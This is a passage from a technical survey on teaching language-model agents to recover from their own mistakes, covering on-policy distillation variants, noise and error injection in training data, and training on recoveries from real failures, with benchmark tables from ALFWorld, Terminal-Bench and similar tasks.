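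This avoids penalizing a student for sensible actions that the teacher would have worded differently. It also reduces the influence of states where the teacher is uncertain. Jin, Min and colleagues, in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that reverse KL gives unstable training signals in such states, and they add forward KL to the loss. But a teacher can also assign high probability to continuing a loop, so SAGE-OPD still depends on the separate judgment of each turn.

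With an 8B teacher, SAGE-OPD raised a 1.7B student's success in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms from 61.9% to 70.2%. A control that used the extra teacher queries for a second rollout reached 64.9%. With a 32B teacher, SAGE-OPD scored 73.9%, below both ordinary distillation (74.9%) and Jin and colleagues' method (79.1%). On ScienceWorld, the same student's success remained very low, rising from 4.7% to 6.7% with the 8B teacher and from 4.0% to 7.4% with the 32B teacher.

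TurnOPD changes the weights for a different reason. Early turns tend to dominate the ordinary loss because every run has them and they have higher divergence. In the ALFWorld experiment with a 4B student, the first three turns made up nearly half the loss, while the deepest third of the reliably measurable turns made up only 3.6% to 4.5%.

TurnOPD begins by giving every token equal weight and gradually moves toward giving every turn equal weight. If turn $t$ has $n_t$ of the run's $N$ tokens, and the run has $T$ turns, its weight is

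$$q_t = (1-\alpha)\frac{n_t}{N} + \frac{\alpha}{T}$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. Suppose a run has ten turns, with 400 tokens in the first and 100 in each of the others. The weight of the first turn falls from 31% to 10%.

TurnOPD also cuts runs short. It occasionally lets some runs continue to the full length to find the turn by which 80% of the successful ones have finished. It normally lets other runs continue at least to that turn, and can let them go longer if the divergence is still high late in the run. On ALFWorld, the 1.7B student's score rose from 83.0% to 86.3%, and the time for 100 updates fell from 4.42 to 1.93 hours. Shortening runs without reweighting saved almost as much time but gave 82.8%, so the improvement came from the reweighting. On questions that require several searches, TurnOPD saved about a third of the time but scored 47.2%, slightly below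 the 47.8% from ordinary distillation.

| Method | Does it repair the states? | Does it change the turns' weights? | Additional teacher work |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCOD, forward | No, it postpones late turns | Only by leaving out late turns | None |
| TCOD, backward | Yes, with a successful opening | No | Successful recordings |
| Guided-OPD | Yes, throughout the run | No | Writing some turns |
| SAGE-OPD | No | Yes | Judging each turn |
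| TurnOPD | No, it cuts off late turns | Yes | None |

The choice of teacher probably matters more than which of these methods is used. The TurnOPD teacher had learned ALFWorld through reinforcement learning and scored 90.8%, and ordinary distillation brought its 1.7B student to 83.0%. In the curriculum-guidance experiments, the general 30B teacher scored 43.6% in familiar ALFWorld rooms, and a student of the same size reached 23.6%. The setups differ in other ways, but Wang and colleagues also conclude that a teacher's skill at the task matters more than its size.

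None of the four methods was tested on repairing software repositories. The agents in Wang and colleagues' tests also saw only their two most recent steps, so an old mistake could still affect the environment but soon disappeared from the text the agent read. Coding agents usually keep much more of their history, so the teacher's scores may be wrong in different ways on their runs.

### When there is no stronger teacher

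A copy of the student that is given written hints can replace a stronger teacher, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. *Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.1-70B as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt included hints written by people, such as instructions for the tools and advice on solving each type of task. The student usually saw none of these hints and learned to act as if it had seen them.

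The training had three rounds. In the first, the hinted model completed tasks, and the student learned to match its token probabilities. This is close to ordinary cloning, because the states came from the teacher. In each later round:

1. The student attempted the training tasks without hints.
2. The researchers looked for recurring mistakes, such as forgetting to print a value, and described them to a language model that found every place where they occurred.
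3. They added a hint about the mistake at the end of the prompt in each of those states.
4. The hinted model wrote several corrected actions.
5. The student trained to match the hinted model's probabilities without seeing the hint.

The later rounds are closer to DAgger than to ordinary on-policy distillation, since the teacher writes the actions. Its probabilities provide more information than the text alone. When Alakuijala and colleagues trained on the text of successful runs instead, they got slightly worse results.

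On ToolQA, a set of questions that require looking up data with tools, success rose from 91.8% after the first round to 95.7% after the second and 97.9% after the third. On OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, it rose from 82.8% to 87.3% and then 90.3%. The untrained model with all the hints in its prompt scored 88.4% on ToolQA and 81.3% on OfficeBench. There were only 32 corrective hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench. The second round of ToolQA training used mistakes from only 99 different states, and the third used mistakes from 68.

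The untrained model scored 96.9% on ToolQA and 89.1% on OfficeBench when its prompt contained only the hints relevant to the task, so the hints mainly brought out abilities it already had. This method does little for a model that can't complete a task even with good advice.

A hinted copy could also score the student's tokens directly, but the choice of hint matters. If a hint names `config.py` as the source of the yamllint bug, the teacher may penalize the student for searching the repository first. The student doesn't have that information in advance, so it might learn to guess. A general hint, such as "check where a setting is read before editing anything", avoids this problem.

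An earlier version of a model can also serve as its teacher. Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen3 model on internal company documents, which lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original model raised the score to 83% without losing the new knowledge. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) does this for agents during reinforcement learning, using earlier checkpoints from the same training run as teachers. It uses them only on the student's failed attempts at problems where the checkpoints do better than the current student.

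### Scores or written corrections

Written corrections are the only option if the teacher's probabilities are unavailable. They are also easier to check, because tests can verify a finished handover but not a token's score. In Li and colleagues' coding experiments, both methods with written corrections solved more tasks than on-policy distillation.

Scoring the student's turns with the teacher's probabilities takes less compute once the student is fairly competent. The scores are most likely to help when the student often gives good actions reasonable probability but picks worse ones, and when its runs stay close to successful ones.

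Before training, a developer can test whether the student already samples actions worth reinforcing. The teacher writes the next action in 50 states from the student's failed runs, and the student samples 20 actions in each state. If at least one sample is equivalent to the teacher's action in most states, scoring can reinforce those samples. If there is almost never a match, the student needs to train on the teacher's written actions. Twenty samples have a 64% chance of including an action that the student takes 5% of the time, so a miss in one state is weak evidence, but misses in nearly all 50 suggest that the student rarely takes the teacher's action.

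The two methods also work in sequence. Written corrections can first give the student some chance of recovering correctly, and on-policy distillation can then raise that chance. The developer should stop distilling if success in complete, unaided runs levels off while the divergence keeps falling, since the student may only be getting better at predicting its own loops.

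## Adding deliberate mistakes and recoveries to the training data

DAgger and on-policy distillation both need fresh runs from the student. A developer can avoid this by putting mistakes into the teacher's runs on purpose and recording how the teacher recovers. The training data then covers some off-course states, and several students can learn from the same recordings. However, the developer has to guess which mistakes a student will make.

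### Noise in driving and robotics

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau trained ALVINN, a small neural network, to steer a vehicle by imitating a human driver. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) recount in *DART* that the car would steer toward the edge of the road and fail to recover. A driver who stays in the lane doesn't demonstrate how to return to it. To address this, Pomerleau shifted the recorded road images sideways, as if the car were off center, and paired them with steering that would bring it back.

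Developers of self-driving cars still do something similar. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur et al., 2025) describes a recent driving policy that drifted on a real road until it straddled the lane boundary. Its developers fixed this by randomly moving the simulated camera during training and teaching the policy to steer back.

Shifting an image works only if there is a rule for computing the correct steering. DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) gets the correction from the demonstrator instead. It adds noise to the robot's controls during the demonstration, so the demonstrator has to correct the robot when it moves off course. The student learns the action the demonstrator intended, while the robot executes the noisy one.

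The noise should resemble the student's own errors, which nobody knows before training. Laskey and colleagues therefore work in rounds. They record demonstrations, train a student, measure how its actions differ from the demonstrator's, and set the noise for the next round to match. They can also increase the noise if they expect the student to make larger errors once it acts alone.

Their analysis compares the student's total disagreement with the teacher in two sets of states. $L_{\text{noisy}}$ is the disagreement in the states that the noisy demonstrations reach, and $L_{\text{own}}$ is the disagreement in the states the student reaches. If the disagreement on each of $T$ steps is between 0 and 1, then

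$$\left|L_{\text{own}} - L_{\text{noisy}}\right| \le T\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{student}} \,\|\, p_{\text{noisy teacher}})}$$

where the two distributions are over whole runs. Without noise, a deterministic teacher never produces a run that contains one of the student's mistakes. The divergence is then infinite and the bound is useless. Noise that gives every action some probability makes the divergence finite, and noise that resembles the student's errors makes it smaller. There is nothing to gain if the student can represent the teacher perfectly and has enough recordings, the same conditions under which plain cloning works.

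Laskey and colleagues tested DART with four people who taught a robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. The robot succeeded in 49% of trials after ordinary demonstrations and in 79% after noisy ones. With stronger noise, it succeeded in 72%, perhaps because people found it harder to demonstrate the task well.

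In simulated walking tasks, DART did about as well as DAgger, with less bad behavior during data collection. For a simulated humanoid, DART's injected noise reduced the teacher's reward by 5%, while the students that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the teacher. A developer whose agent works on real accounts or servers might prefer injected noise for this reason.

### Why small noise is enough for a robot

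Errors in continuous control can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the teacher itself recovers easily. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) show in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that adding noise to some of the demonstrations can prevent this.

A simple example shows the mechanism. Suppose a car is $x_t$ centimeters from the middle of its lane, and its next position depends on the steering $u_t$:

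$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t$$

The teacher steers with $u_t = -0.7\,x_t$, which halves the distance on every step. In clean recordings the car is always near the middle, so the teacher hardly steers. A student that never steers would fit those recordings almost perfectly. But if it drifted 1 centimeter off, it would be about 38 centimeters off 20 steps later. Noise pushes the recorded car to either side, so the recordings clearly show the teacher's corrections.

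Zhang and colleagues assume that the teacher can recover, so that the effect of any disturbance fades geometrically, as it does here. Under that assumption, they conclude that noise of a fixed strength is enough, without repeated rounds of student runs and teacher corrections. In one of their simulated tasks, such noise was more reliable than DAgger or DART. Laskey and colleagues had found that undirected noise worked badly, but they tried only one strength, which may explain the difference.

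### What carries over to text

DART's rule for setting the noise also has a version for separate actions, such as the buttons on a game controller. If $J$ is the number of steps on which student and teacher choose differently, the best error rate is

$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{\mathbb{E}[J]}{T}$$

If a student model chooses a materially different command from the teacher's on 8 of 100 held-out teacher turns, the developer would inject an error on about 8% of turns. This probably underestimates the student's error rate, since students tend to err more often once they are off course.

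The rule sets how often to inject an error, but choosing which error to inject is much harder for text. With five buttons, a random wrong button has a one-in-four chance of being the one the student would have pressed, whereas a random wrong text action is almost certain to be one that no student would write. Text also has no equivalent of a slight push, since a one-character change to a shell command may do nothing or may delete a different directory.

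The argument from exponential growth doesn't carry over either. Zhang and colleagues contrast continuous control with discrete settings such as language modeling, where errors grow more slowly with the length of the task, if at all. The basic method does carry over, which is to execute a wrong action and train on the teacher's correction. The teacher must still be able to recover from the mistake, so deleting a database with no backup makes a poor training example.

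### Building a run with an injected error

The published methods differ in detail, but a careful version has these steps:

1. Sort the student's errors by type, and choose which types to inject.
2. At some turn of a teacher run, have a model write a plausible wrong action, with reasoning that would lead to it.
3. Execute the action and record the result. A language model can also make up the result, which is cheaper but less accurate.
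4. Have the teacher find the problem, repair it and finish the task.
5. Run the verifier.
6. Mask the wrong turn in the loss.
7. Mix the run with clean runs.

The student learns the recovery through the ordinary cloning loss, while the mistake and its result stay in the context. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) trains models to continue from flawed reasoning in the same way.

For the yamllint bug, the run might look like this:

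| Turn | Content | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The teacher searches the repository for `ignore` | Yes |
| 2, injected | "The linter applies this setting, so the fault is probably there." Opens `linter.py` | No |
| Result of turn 2 | The text of `linter.py` | No |
| 3 | "This file only uses the setting. I need to see where the program loads it." Opens `config.py` | Yes |
| 4 | The teacher makes `config.py` accept a list | Yes |
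| 5 | The teacher runs the tests and submits | Yes |

Opening a file changes nothing on disk, so the developer can reuse turns 4 and 5 from the original clean run if their wording fits the detour. If turn 2 had edited `linter.py`, the teacher would have to undo the edit, and the developer would have to rerun all the later commands.

The recovery should also rely only on what the agent has seen. A model that knows which error it injected can easily write a recovery that gives the right answer before the agent has evidence for it. If the agent said in turn 3 that `config.py` accepts only a single string, the student would learn to state diagnoses without evidence.

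This example covers only one brief mistake, whereas the real yamllint student spent 29 turns reading files. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, show how to add a loop to the training data. In about 5–7% of cases, their customer-support student repeated a tool call after getting an empty result, even when the harness told it it had already made the call. They found teacher runs with an empty result and inserted two more identical calls, followed by the exact message the harness gives in production. They masked the inserted calls. In one version the agent then ended the conversation, and in the other it took the teacher's original next step.

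The errors and messages in this data are realistic, but its effect on loops is unknown. Stoianov and colleagues trained all the students they compared with such examples, and they measured answer quality rather than how often the students looped. Students trained on 10% or 25% of the data still fell into loops, so the examples alone were not enough to prevent them.

### Failures the agent did not cause

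Many errors in an agent's transcript come from outside the agent. A service may time out or return corrupted data even when the request was correct. The agent still needs a suitable response, such as retrying, using another tool, or stopping and reporting the problem.

Service failures such as timeouts are easier to inject realistically than an agent's own mistakes. Their frequency usually depends little on the student's behavior, so a developer can copy the rate and the messages from production logs, and the data stays useful when the student changes. The call before the failure was correct, so there is no reason to mask it in the training loss.

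In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) built more than 50,000 runs with tool failures and recoveries. They started from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, cut each run off at the first failure, and had GPT-5 write the recovery. Training put extra weight on the text that followed a "Recovery:" label. At run time, the agent could look up the most similar of 55 or more example failures and follow the recovery listed for it.

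The table shows the percentage of failures that the agents recovered from on the paper's own benchmark. Agents in the "clean runs" column trained on successful ToolBench runs.

| Base model | No extra training | Clean runs | Recovery training, no lookup | Recovery training and lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8 | 32.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7 | 33.5 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 79.8 |
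| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9 | 51.4 | 81.2 | 96.1 |

Training alone, without the lookup, greatly improved recovery for three of the four models but had no effect on Llama's. It had a smaller effect on task success, which was higher than after clean training for Qwen (66.3% versus 60.4%) and AM-Thinking (70.9% versus 56.8%), the same for Gemma, and lower for Llama (42.7% versus 47.3%).

Much of the full system's benefit therefore came from the lookup. CRITIC, a baseline that critiques individual tool calls at run time, had access to recovery instructions 70% of the time and recovered more often than the trained agents did without their lookup. A developer who knows which tool failures to expect should probably try putting the instructions in the prompt before building a training set.

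These results may also overstate how well the agents would do with real tools. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the runs, using guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies. Vuddanti and colleagues also report results for unfamiliar failures, but these don't independently confirm the others, because each of the four models has the same recovery rate, to the decimal, as on the ordinary benchmark.

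### Injected mistakes in terminal tasks

In *TermiGen*, Zhu, Nie and colleagues (2026) injected mistakes made by the agent itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the runs, and on each turn there was a 20% chance that their program would prompt it to make a mistake. The mistake could be a misreading of the situation, a malformed command, a tool that didn't exist, a neglected requirement or a skipped check. In a separate role as critic, Claude rejected mistakes that were implausible or wouldn't produce an informative message. On the next turn without a prompt to make a mistake, Claude had to diagnose and repair the damage. Runs averaged 25.5 turns, so an average run would contain about five injected mistakes.

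In one example, the task is to solve a set of constraints on a password. The injected command runs the solver with the wrong settings, and the solver rejects the `>=` sign. Claude works out that the file declares a type of logic without integer arithmetic and runs the solver again with a different type.

Zhu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on several versions of the data and tested it on Terminal-Bench 1.0, an earlier version of the benchmark.

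| Training data | Runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.5% |
| Ordinary runs | 800 | 21.8% |
| Injected mistakes, simulated command output | 800 | 22.5% |
| Injected mistakes, real command output | 800 | 25.0% |
| Injected mistakes, only runs that passed every test | 2,040 | 25.0% |
| Injected mistakes, all runs | 3,291 | 31.3% |

In the cleanest comparison, between the two sets of 800 runs with real output, the model trained on injected mistakes scored 3.2 points higher. That gain is modest, since the best model's score had a spread of 1.8 points over three evaluations. The experiment also matched the number of runs but not the number of tokens, and runs with mistakes and repairs are probably longer. The rise from 25.0% to 31.3% came from adding runs that failed some of the tests. These runs may have helped because they covered harder tasks.

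Simulated output removed most of the benefit. Zhu and colleagues had Claude examine 50 simulated runs, and it found that 26% contained output a real terminal wouldn't have produced. Often the simulator printed a confirmation for a command that is normally silent. More seriously, it sometimes gave the wrong cause for an error, which could teach a student model to use administrator rights when the actual problem is a misspelled path.

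The paper doesn't mention masking the injected mistakes. If the student trained on them, it was learning to make mistakes as well as repair them, and masking might give a larger gain. The scores also measure only task completion, so they can't show whether the student got better at recovering or learned more about terminals in general.

### A mistake earlier in the history

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) uses injected mistakes without executing them in the environment. It takes a state from a teacher run and samples the student's next action there. If that action differs from the teacher's, training makes the teacher's action more likely relative to the student's.

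One way to vary the data is to insert a wrong tool call and its error message earlier in the history. In one example, an agent has found a customer's ID and should now look up an order. The altered history adds a product search that returns nothing. The agent then remarks that the previous call failed and looks up the order, as in the original run.

On a version of StableToolBench with altered tool descriptions, a 2B Qwen student scored 85.5% with this variation and 78.5% without it, and a 4B Gemma student scored 72.8% with it and 65.3% without it. The test changes tool names and formats, adds irrelevant tools and shortens descriptions, but it doesn't measure recovery. The variation may simply make students less dependent on the exact wording of the context.

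Inserting mistakes also helped only in combination with another variation, which rewrites tool names and call formats. The Qwen student scored 76.6% with neither variation and 75.3% with the inserted mistakes alone. Each inserted call uses an arbitrary existing tool, so it may look nothing like the student's real mistakes. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that their method can't reach new states that the student's own behavior creates over a long task.

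### When real mistakes look different

The strongest evidence against injected errors comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) to multiply four-digit numbers and solve four-by-four Sudoku puzzles step by step. They trained one version of each model only on correct solutions and another on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four injected errors.

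To inject an error, they replaced a correct step with three steps:

1. a wrong version of the step, which they masked from the loss
2. the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake"
3. the original correct step.

For example, a solution might add 9,872 and 86,380 to get 106,252 instead of 96,252, announce the mistake and then give the right sum.

To make the errors realistic, Wu and colleagues read the mistakes of models trained on correct solutions and wrote a program to imitate them. For multiplication, half the errors in addition steps involved a missing or unnecessary carry, and most of the others changed one or two digits. For Sudoku, half the errors were invalid moves, and the rest were moves that the puzzle didn't yet force.

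They then checked the imitation against 100 real multiplication errors from each model. For each error, the program generated 10,000 wrong versions of the same step. These included the model's exact error 95.3% of the time for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for Gemma 3 and 96.0% for Llama 3.2.

Training with injected errors raised multiplication accuracy by less than 5 points. It raised Sudoku accuracy by roughly 10 points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma. These gains are smaller than one might expect, given that the models were trained on perfect examples of how to correct their own mistakes.

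Wu and colleagues explain this with a second test, in which they cut solutions off just after the first error and let the model continue. Some of the errors came from the injection program, and others were real errors by the model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Measure | Injected errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognized | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognized | 83% | 20% |
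| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognized | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

Even when Qwen recognized an error, it often failed to correct it. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a real multiplication error, it wrote the same wrong step again. Sampling at a higher temperature or giving the correction steps more weight in training made little difference.

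### Why coverage was not enough

An error counted as covered if the program produced it at least once in 10,000 attempts. An error that the program produces only 0.03% of the time has a 95% chance of being counted as covered, yet the student might never see it in training. But rarity can't fully explain the uncorrected errors. For Qwen, the program gave the exact real error a probability above 15% in 70% of cases, and the model still corrected only 40% of real multiplication errors.

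Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the context in which errors appear. Their program inserts errors at random places, whereas a model's own errors occur at steps that are difficult for it. A student could detect most inserted errors because they differ from what it would have written, but this shortcut fails on errors it wrote itself. That would also explain why Qwen repeated the same wrong step after stating that it had made a mistake.

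The same thing could happen in the yamllint example. If a developer makes a capable teacher open `linter.py` at random, the student may learn to leave a file it would never have opened and get no better at leaving the files it mistakes for the right ones.

The difficulty of checking steps doesn't seem to explain the result. Verifying a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it, but a Sudoku move is easy to check against the rules, and Qwen's recognition of real errors still fell to 8% on Sudoku. However, the coverage check included only multiplication, so the Sudoku errors may have been less realistic.

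The real errors also came from a model related to the student but trained only on correct solutions. The student trained with injected errors may make somewhat different mistakes and might recover from those more or less often.

### Comparing the positive and negative results

| Study | Source of the error | Does something reveal the error? | Result compared with clean data | Did the test include real model errors? |
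|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vuddanti and colleagues | Tools | Usually | Recovery about 30 to 40 points higher for three models without lookup, unchanged for one | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Agent | Yes, by design | 3.2 points more tasks solved | Only through task success |
| Chen and Yuille | Agent, arbitrary tool | Yes | About 7 points on altered tool descriptions | Not measured separately |
| Wu and colleagues | Model, in its reasoning | No | 0 to about 10 points more problems solved | Yes |

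The studies don't directly contradict each other. In the multiplication and Sudoku tasks, the model gets no feedback from an environment when a step is wrong, so it has to detect its own errors. A terminal agent that types a nonexistent option gets an error message however confident it was, and injected examples can plausibly teach it how to respond.

This suggests that injection works best for mistakes that produce a visible error. In takeover tests, Hu and colleagues found that many of the most damaging mistakes stay hidden for a long time. None of the positive results shows that injected examples help with these hidden mistakes. For example, an agent that misunderstands a bug can read the wrong file for many turns without getting an error message. The multiplication and Sudoku results are probably a better guide to that case than the tool-failure results.

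Larger models might generalize better from injected errors. The terminal student had more than 20 times as many parameters as the models Wu and colleagues trained. But no experiment has compared injected and real errors at that size in an environment with tools, so a developer shouldn't assume they do.

Errors written by a language model may also be unrealistic. In early experiments by Wu and colleagues, models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made one that nobody would make. A screening step like the one Zhu and colleagues used should catch some of these, but it is less likely to show whether a particular student would make the same mistake.

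### Checks before using injected errors

A developer can start by collecting 100 errors from the student's own runs and comparing them with 100 injected ones, recording each error's type, when it occurs, how long it lasts and whether the environment reveals it. If most real errors are long detours that trigger no error message, and most injected ones are typing mistakes that trigger one immediately, the injected data will probably do little to fix the student's main problem.

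The most informative test is to start the trained student from injected errors and from real ones, then compare how often it finishes the task. The real errors should come from runs that weren't used to design the injected ones. With 100 cases of each kind and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. A 10-point gap would therefore be inconclusive, but a gap as large as Qwen's drop from 94% to 8% would be obvious within a few dozen cases.

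The comparison also needs a control student trained on the same number of tokens from clean runs of the same tasks. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), the source of Hu and colleagues' takeover test, includes such a control.

Injected data can also teach unwanted habits. The developer should check whether the student now makes the injected mistakes more often, which would suggest a fault in the masking. The student may also learn to report mistakes it hasn't made. Wu and colleagues didn't penalize a model for announcing a mistake after a correct step, as long as the next step was right. For a coding agent, an unnecessary correction may only waste a turn, but it could also undo a working fix. The developer can test for these false alarms by giving the student error-free histories and counting how often it claims to have made a mistake.

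If the student recovers from injected errors but not from its own, more of the same data is unlikely to help. Xie and colleagues suspected that the injected mistakes in the terminal data didn't match the ones their agents made, and collected recoveries from the agents' real failures instead.

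## Training on recoveries from an agent's real failures

When an agent fails a task, its history and environment both contain its mistake. If another attempt starts from there and succeeds, the developer gets a demonstration of recovery from an error the agent really made. In October 2026, two groups published large pipelines for this: Xie and colleagues' ReTerm for terminal agents, and Hu and colleagues' ReRail for computer-use agents.

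### From a failed run to a training example

Both pipelines follow roughly these steps:

1. Run agents on tasks that have a verifier, and record each run so that its machine state can be restored later.
2. Keep the runs that fail.
3. Restore the machine to the end of a failed run, or to an earlier point after the mistake.
4. Have a model continue from there, with advice about the failure if necessary.
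5. Keep the continuation only if the verifier accepts the result.
6. Discard continuations that contain malformed tool calls, break the task's rules or repeat failed commands.
7. Delete the advice, and anything in the continuation that depends on it.
8. Train on the continuation, with the failed history in the context but masked from the loss.

Running the tests can change the machine, so Xie and colleagues pause it and save a snapshot before they run the verifier.

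Suppose the yamllint student wrongly edits `linter.py` at turn 12, submits, and fails the tests. The restored machine still contains the bad edit. The continuation has to undo it, then find and fix the fault in `config.py`. The student trains only on the continuation's turns.

The data is only as good as the verifier, and automatically written checks can be very weak. Hu and colleagues found that many of their checks tested only whether a run's values agreed with each other, so an agent that used the same wrong total everywhere could pass. They changed the checks to compute the expected result from known correct values and to compare the final data with a correct run. They then reran the workflows with deliberately wrong intermediate values. The improved checks caught at least half of the wrong values in 327 of 417 candidate tasks, compared with only 3 without the changes, but they still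 missed a third of the wrong values overall.

### Where the recovery starts and who writes it

In ReTerm, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model attempts each terminal task several times. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, takes over only after each failed attempt has ended. It is told that the attempt failed, but not which tests failed.

The teacher receives written instructions to inspect what the student's attempt left behind, reread the task, diagnose the failure, and decide what to keep, repair or discard. The instructions also call for a new test, because the student's own tests may be based on its wrong assumptions. After filtering, Xie and colleagues had about 10,000 recoveries, 87.8% of which took at most 32 turns.

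ReRail uses the same kind of office workflows and the same cut points as Hu and colleagues' takeover test, from 0 to 25 steps after the root cause. The model that will later be trained, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, tries to finish the task with increasingly detailed hints:

- the step that was wrong
- the observation that contradicts it
- the data that the error affected.

The model gets eight attempts at each of the three levels of hint detail. If all 24 fail, a stronger teacher gets one attempt with the most detailed hint. The first continuation that passes the verifier becomes a training example. In the yamllint case, the hints might name the edit at turn 12, then point to the line in `config.py` that accepts only a single string, and then list the files the agent has changed since.

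Hu and colleagues ended up with 8,577 training runs. They list 3,350 attempts by the teacher, so the student must have written at least 61% of the recoveries. These recoveries are in the student's own style and within its ability, which avoids the problem of a student that cannot copy its teacher. But the data contains no examples for states that neither model can repair, and those are probably where the student most needs help.

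| | ReTerm | ReRail |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | End of the failed attempt | 0 to 25 steps after the root cause |
| Author of the recovery | Stronger teacher | Student with hints, then a teacher |
| Does the developer have to find the root cause? | No | Yes |
| How the machine gets back to the failure | Snapshot | Replay of the recorded actions |
| Warning in the training examples | The previous attempt failed | None |

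The warning may be a weakness of ReTerm. Xie and colleagues remove the long instructions before training, but they still warn the student in a short prompt that the last attempt failed and that its effects remain in the environment. This suits cases where a user reports that a fix didn't work. But an agent working alone gets no such message, and a student trained this way might look for mistakes only when told to. Neither group compared training with and without the warning.

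### Recovery runs compared with successful runs

The best evidence that recoveries teach something extra comes from an experiment by Hu and colleagues, who trained the same base model on two datasets with equal numbers of tokens. One contained recoveries, and the other contained successful runs of the same workflows from the beginning.

The table gives percentages. The recovery columns are averages over unwarned takeovers from the base model's own failures, at all six depths. For full recovery and the clean-start scores, a task counts as solved if at least one of three runs completes it.

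| Training data | Errors noticed | Partial credit | Full recovery | MyPCBench, clean start | Odysseys, clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 24.1 |
| Successful runs | 23.6 | 10.7 | 0.3 | 13.8 | 28.4 |
| Recovery runs | 35.2 | 16.1 | 1.9 | 24.5 | 34.9 |

Training on recovery runs raised the share of errors the model noticed by 15.3 points, compared with 3.7 points for training on successful runs. Recovery runs also helped more when the model started a task from scratch, both on MyPCBench and on Odysseys, a set of tasks on live websites that the training didn't cover. This may be because a long task rarely goes perfectly even then. A recovery from an early mistake also demonstrates most of the rest of the task.

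But the trained model almost never repaired the damage completely. Its full recovery rate was 4.7% immediately after the mistake, 1.8% after 15 more steps, and zero after 20 or 25. At 25 steps, it detected 29.0% of the errors, compared with 15.6% for the base model, but completed none of the tasks.

This may be partly because the tasks were too hard for this model. Each workflow typically combines three MyPCBench tasks, and the trained model solved only 24.5% of those tasks individually in three tries. It would probably have failed many of the workflows even with a correct history, so the zeros don't prove that recoveries can't teach repair.

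Scores were higher on states from stronger agents' failures. Starting immediately after the mistake, the trained model fully recovered from 12.7% of EvoCUA-32B's errors, compared with 6.4% for EvoCUA-32B itself. On Kimi-K3's errors, the trained model scored 16.6% and Kimi-K3 scored 11.6%. This comparison puts Kimi-K3 at a disadvantage, because the states come from runs it had already failed. At a depth of 20, Kimi-K3 still did better than the trained model, scoring 23.1% against 15.2%.

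The comparison of training data also has a weakness. Hu and colleagues describe the control data only as successful executions of the same workflows. If stronger agents produced those runs, the two sets differ in which agents produced them as well as in whether they contain errors. Workflows that an agent can complete from a clean start may also be easier. A stricter control would have the student complete the same workflows from a clean start, with similar hints.

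### Branching from failures during reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on recoveries alone raised the ReTerm model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 20.2% to 25.8%. Xie and colleagues didn't train a version on the same amount of ordinary successful runs, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from learning to recover.

A fixed set of recoveries, like a fixed set of handovers, becomes outdated as the student stops making the mistakes it covers. For example, once the yamllint student has learned to look in `config.py`, it may add list support that breaks the old single-string setting, and the data has no recovery from that mistake.

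Xie and colleagues therefore collect new failures during reinforcement learning. Their method extends GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which makes several attempts at a task and compares each result with the group's average. If attempt $i$ gets reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each pass gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

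In ordinary GRPO, every attempt starts at the beginning of the task. Xie and colleagues add groups that start from a failure:

1. In each update, the agent makes 16 attempts at each of 8 tasks from the beginning.
2. For every task with at least one failed attempt, the training program saves the history and machine state of one failure in a queue.
3. The agent also makes 16 attempts to recover from each of 2 failures in the queue, with the newest failures first.
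4. Both kinds of group contribute to the update, and the oldest failures leave the queue when it is full.

All 16 recovery attempts start after the same mistake, so differences in reward come from how the agent deals with it. In an ordinary group, an agent can earn the same reward by avoiding the mistake, and few attempts may include it.

As in ordinary GRPO, a group provides no learning signal if every attempt in it fails. If the agent has a 5% chance of repairing a failure on each attempt, every attempt fails in 44% of groups of 16, so it helps to fine-tune the agent on demonstrated recoveries first.

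| Training | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Fine-tuning on recoveries | 25.8% |
| Standard GRPO | 28.0% |
| GRPO that branches from failures | 34.8% |

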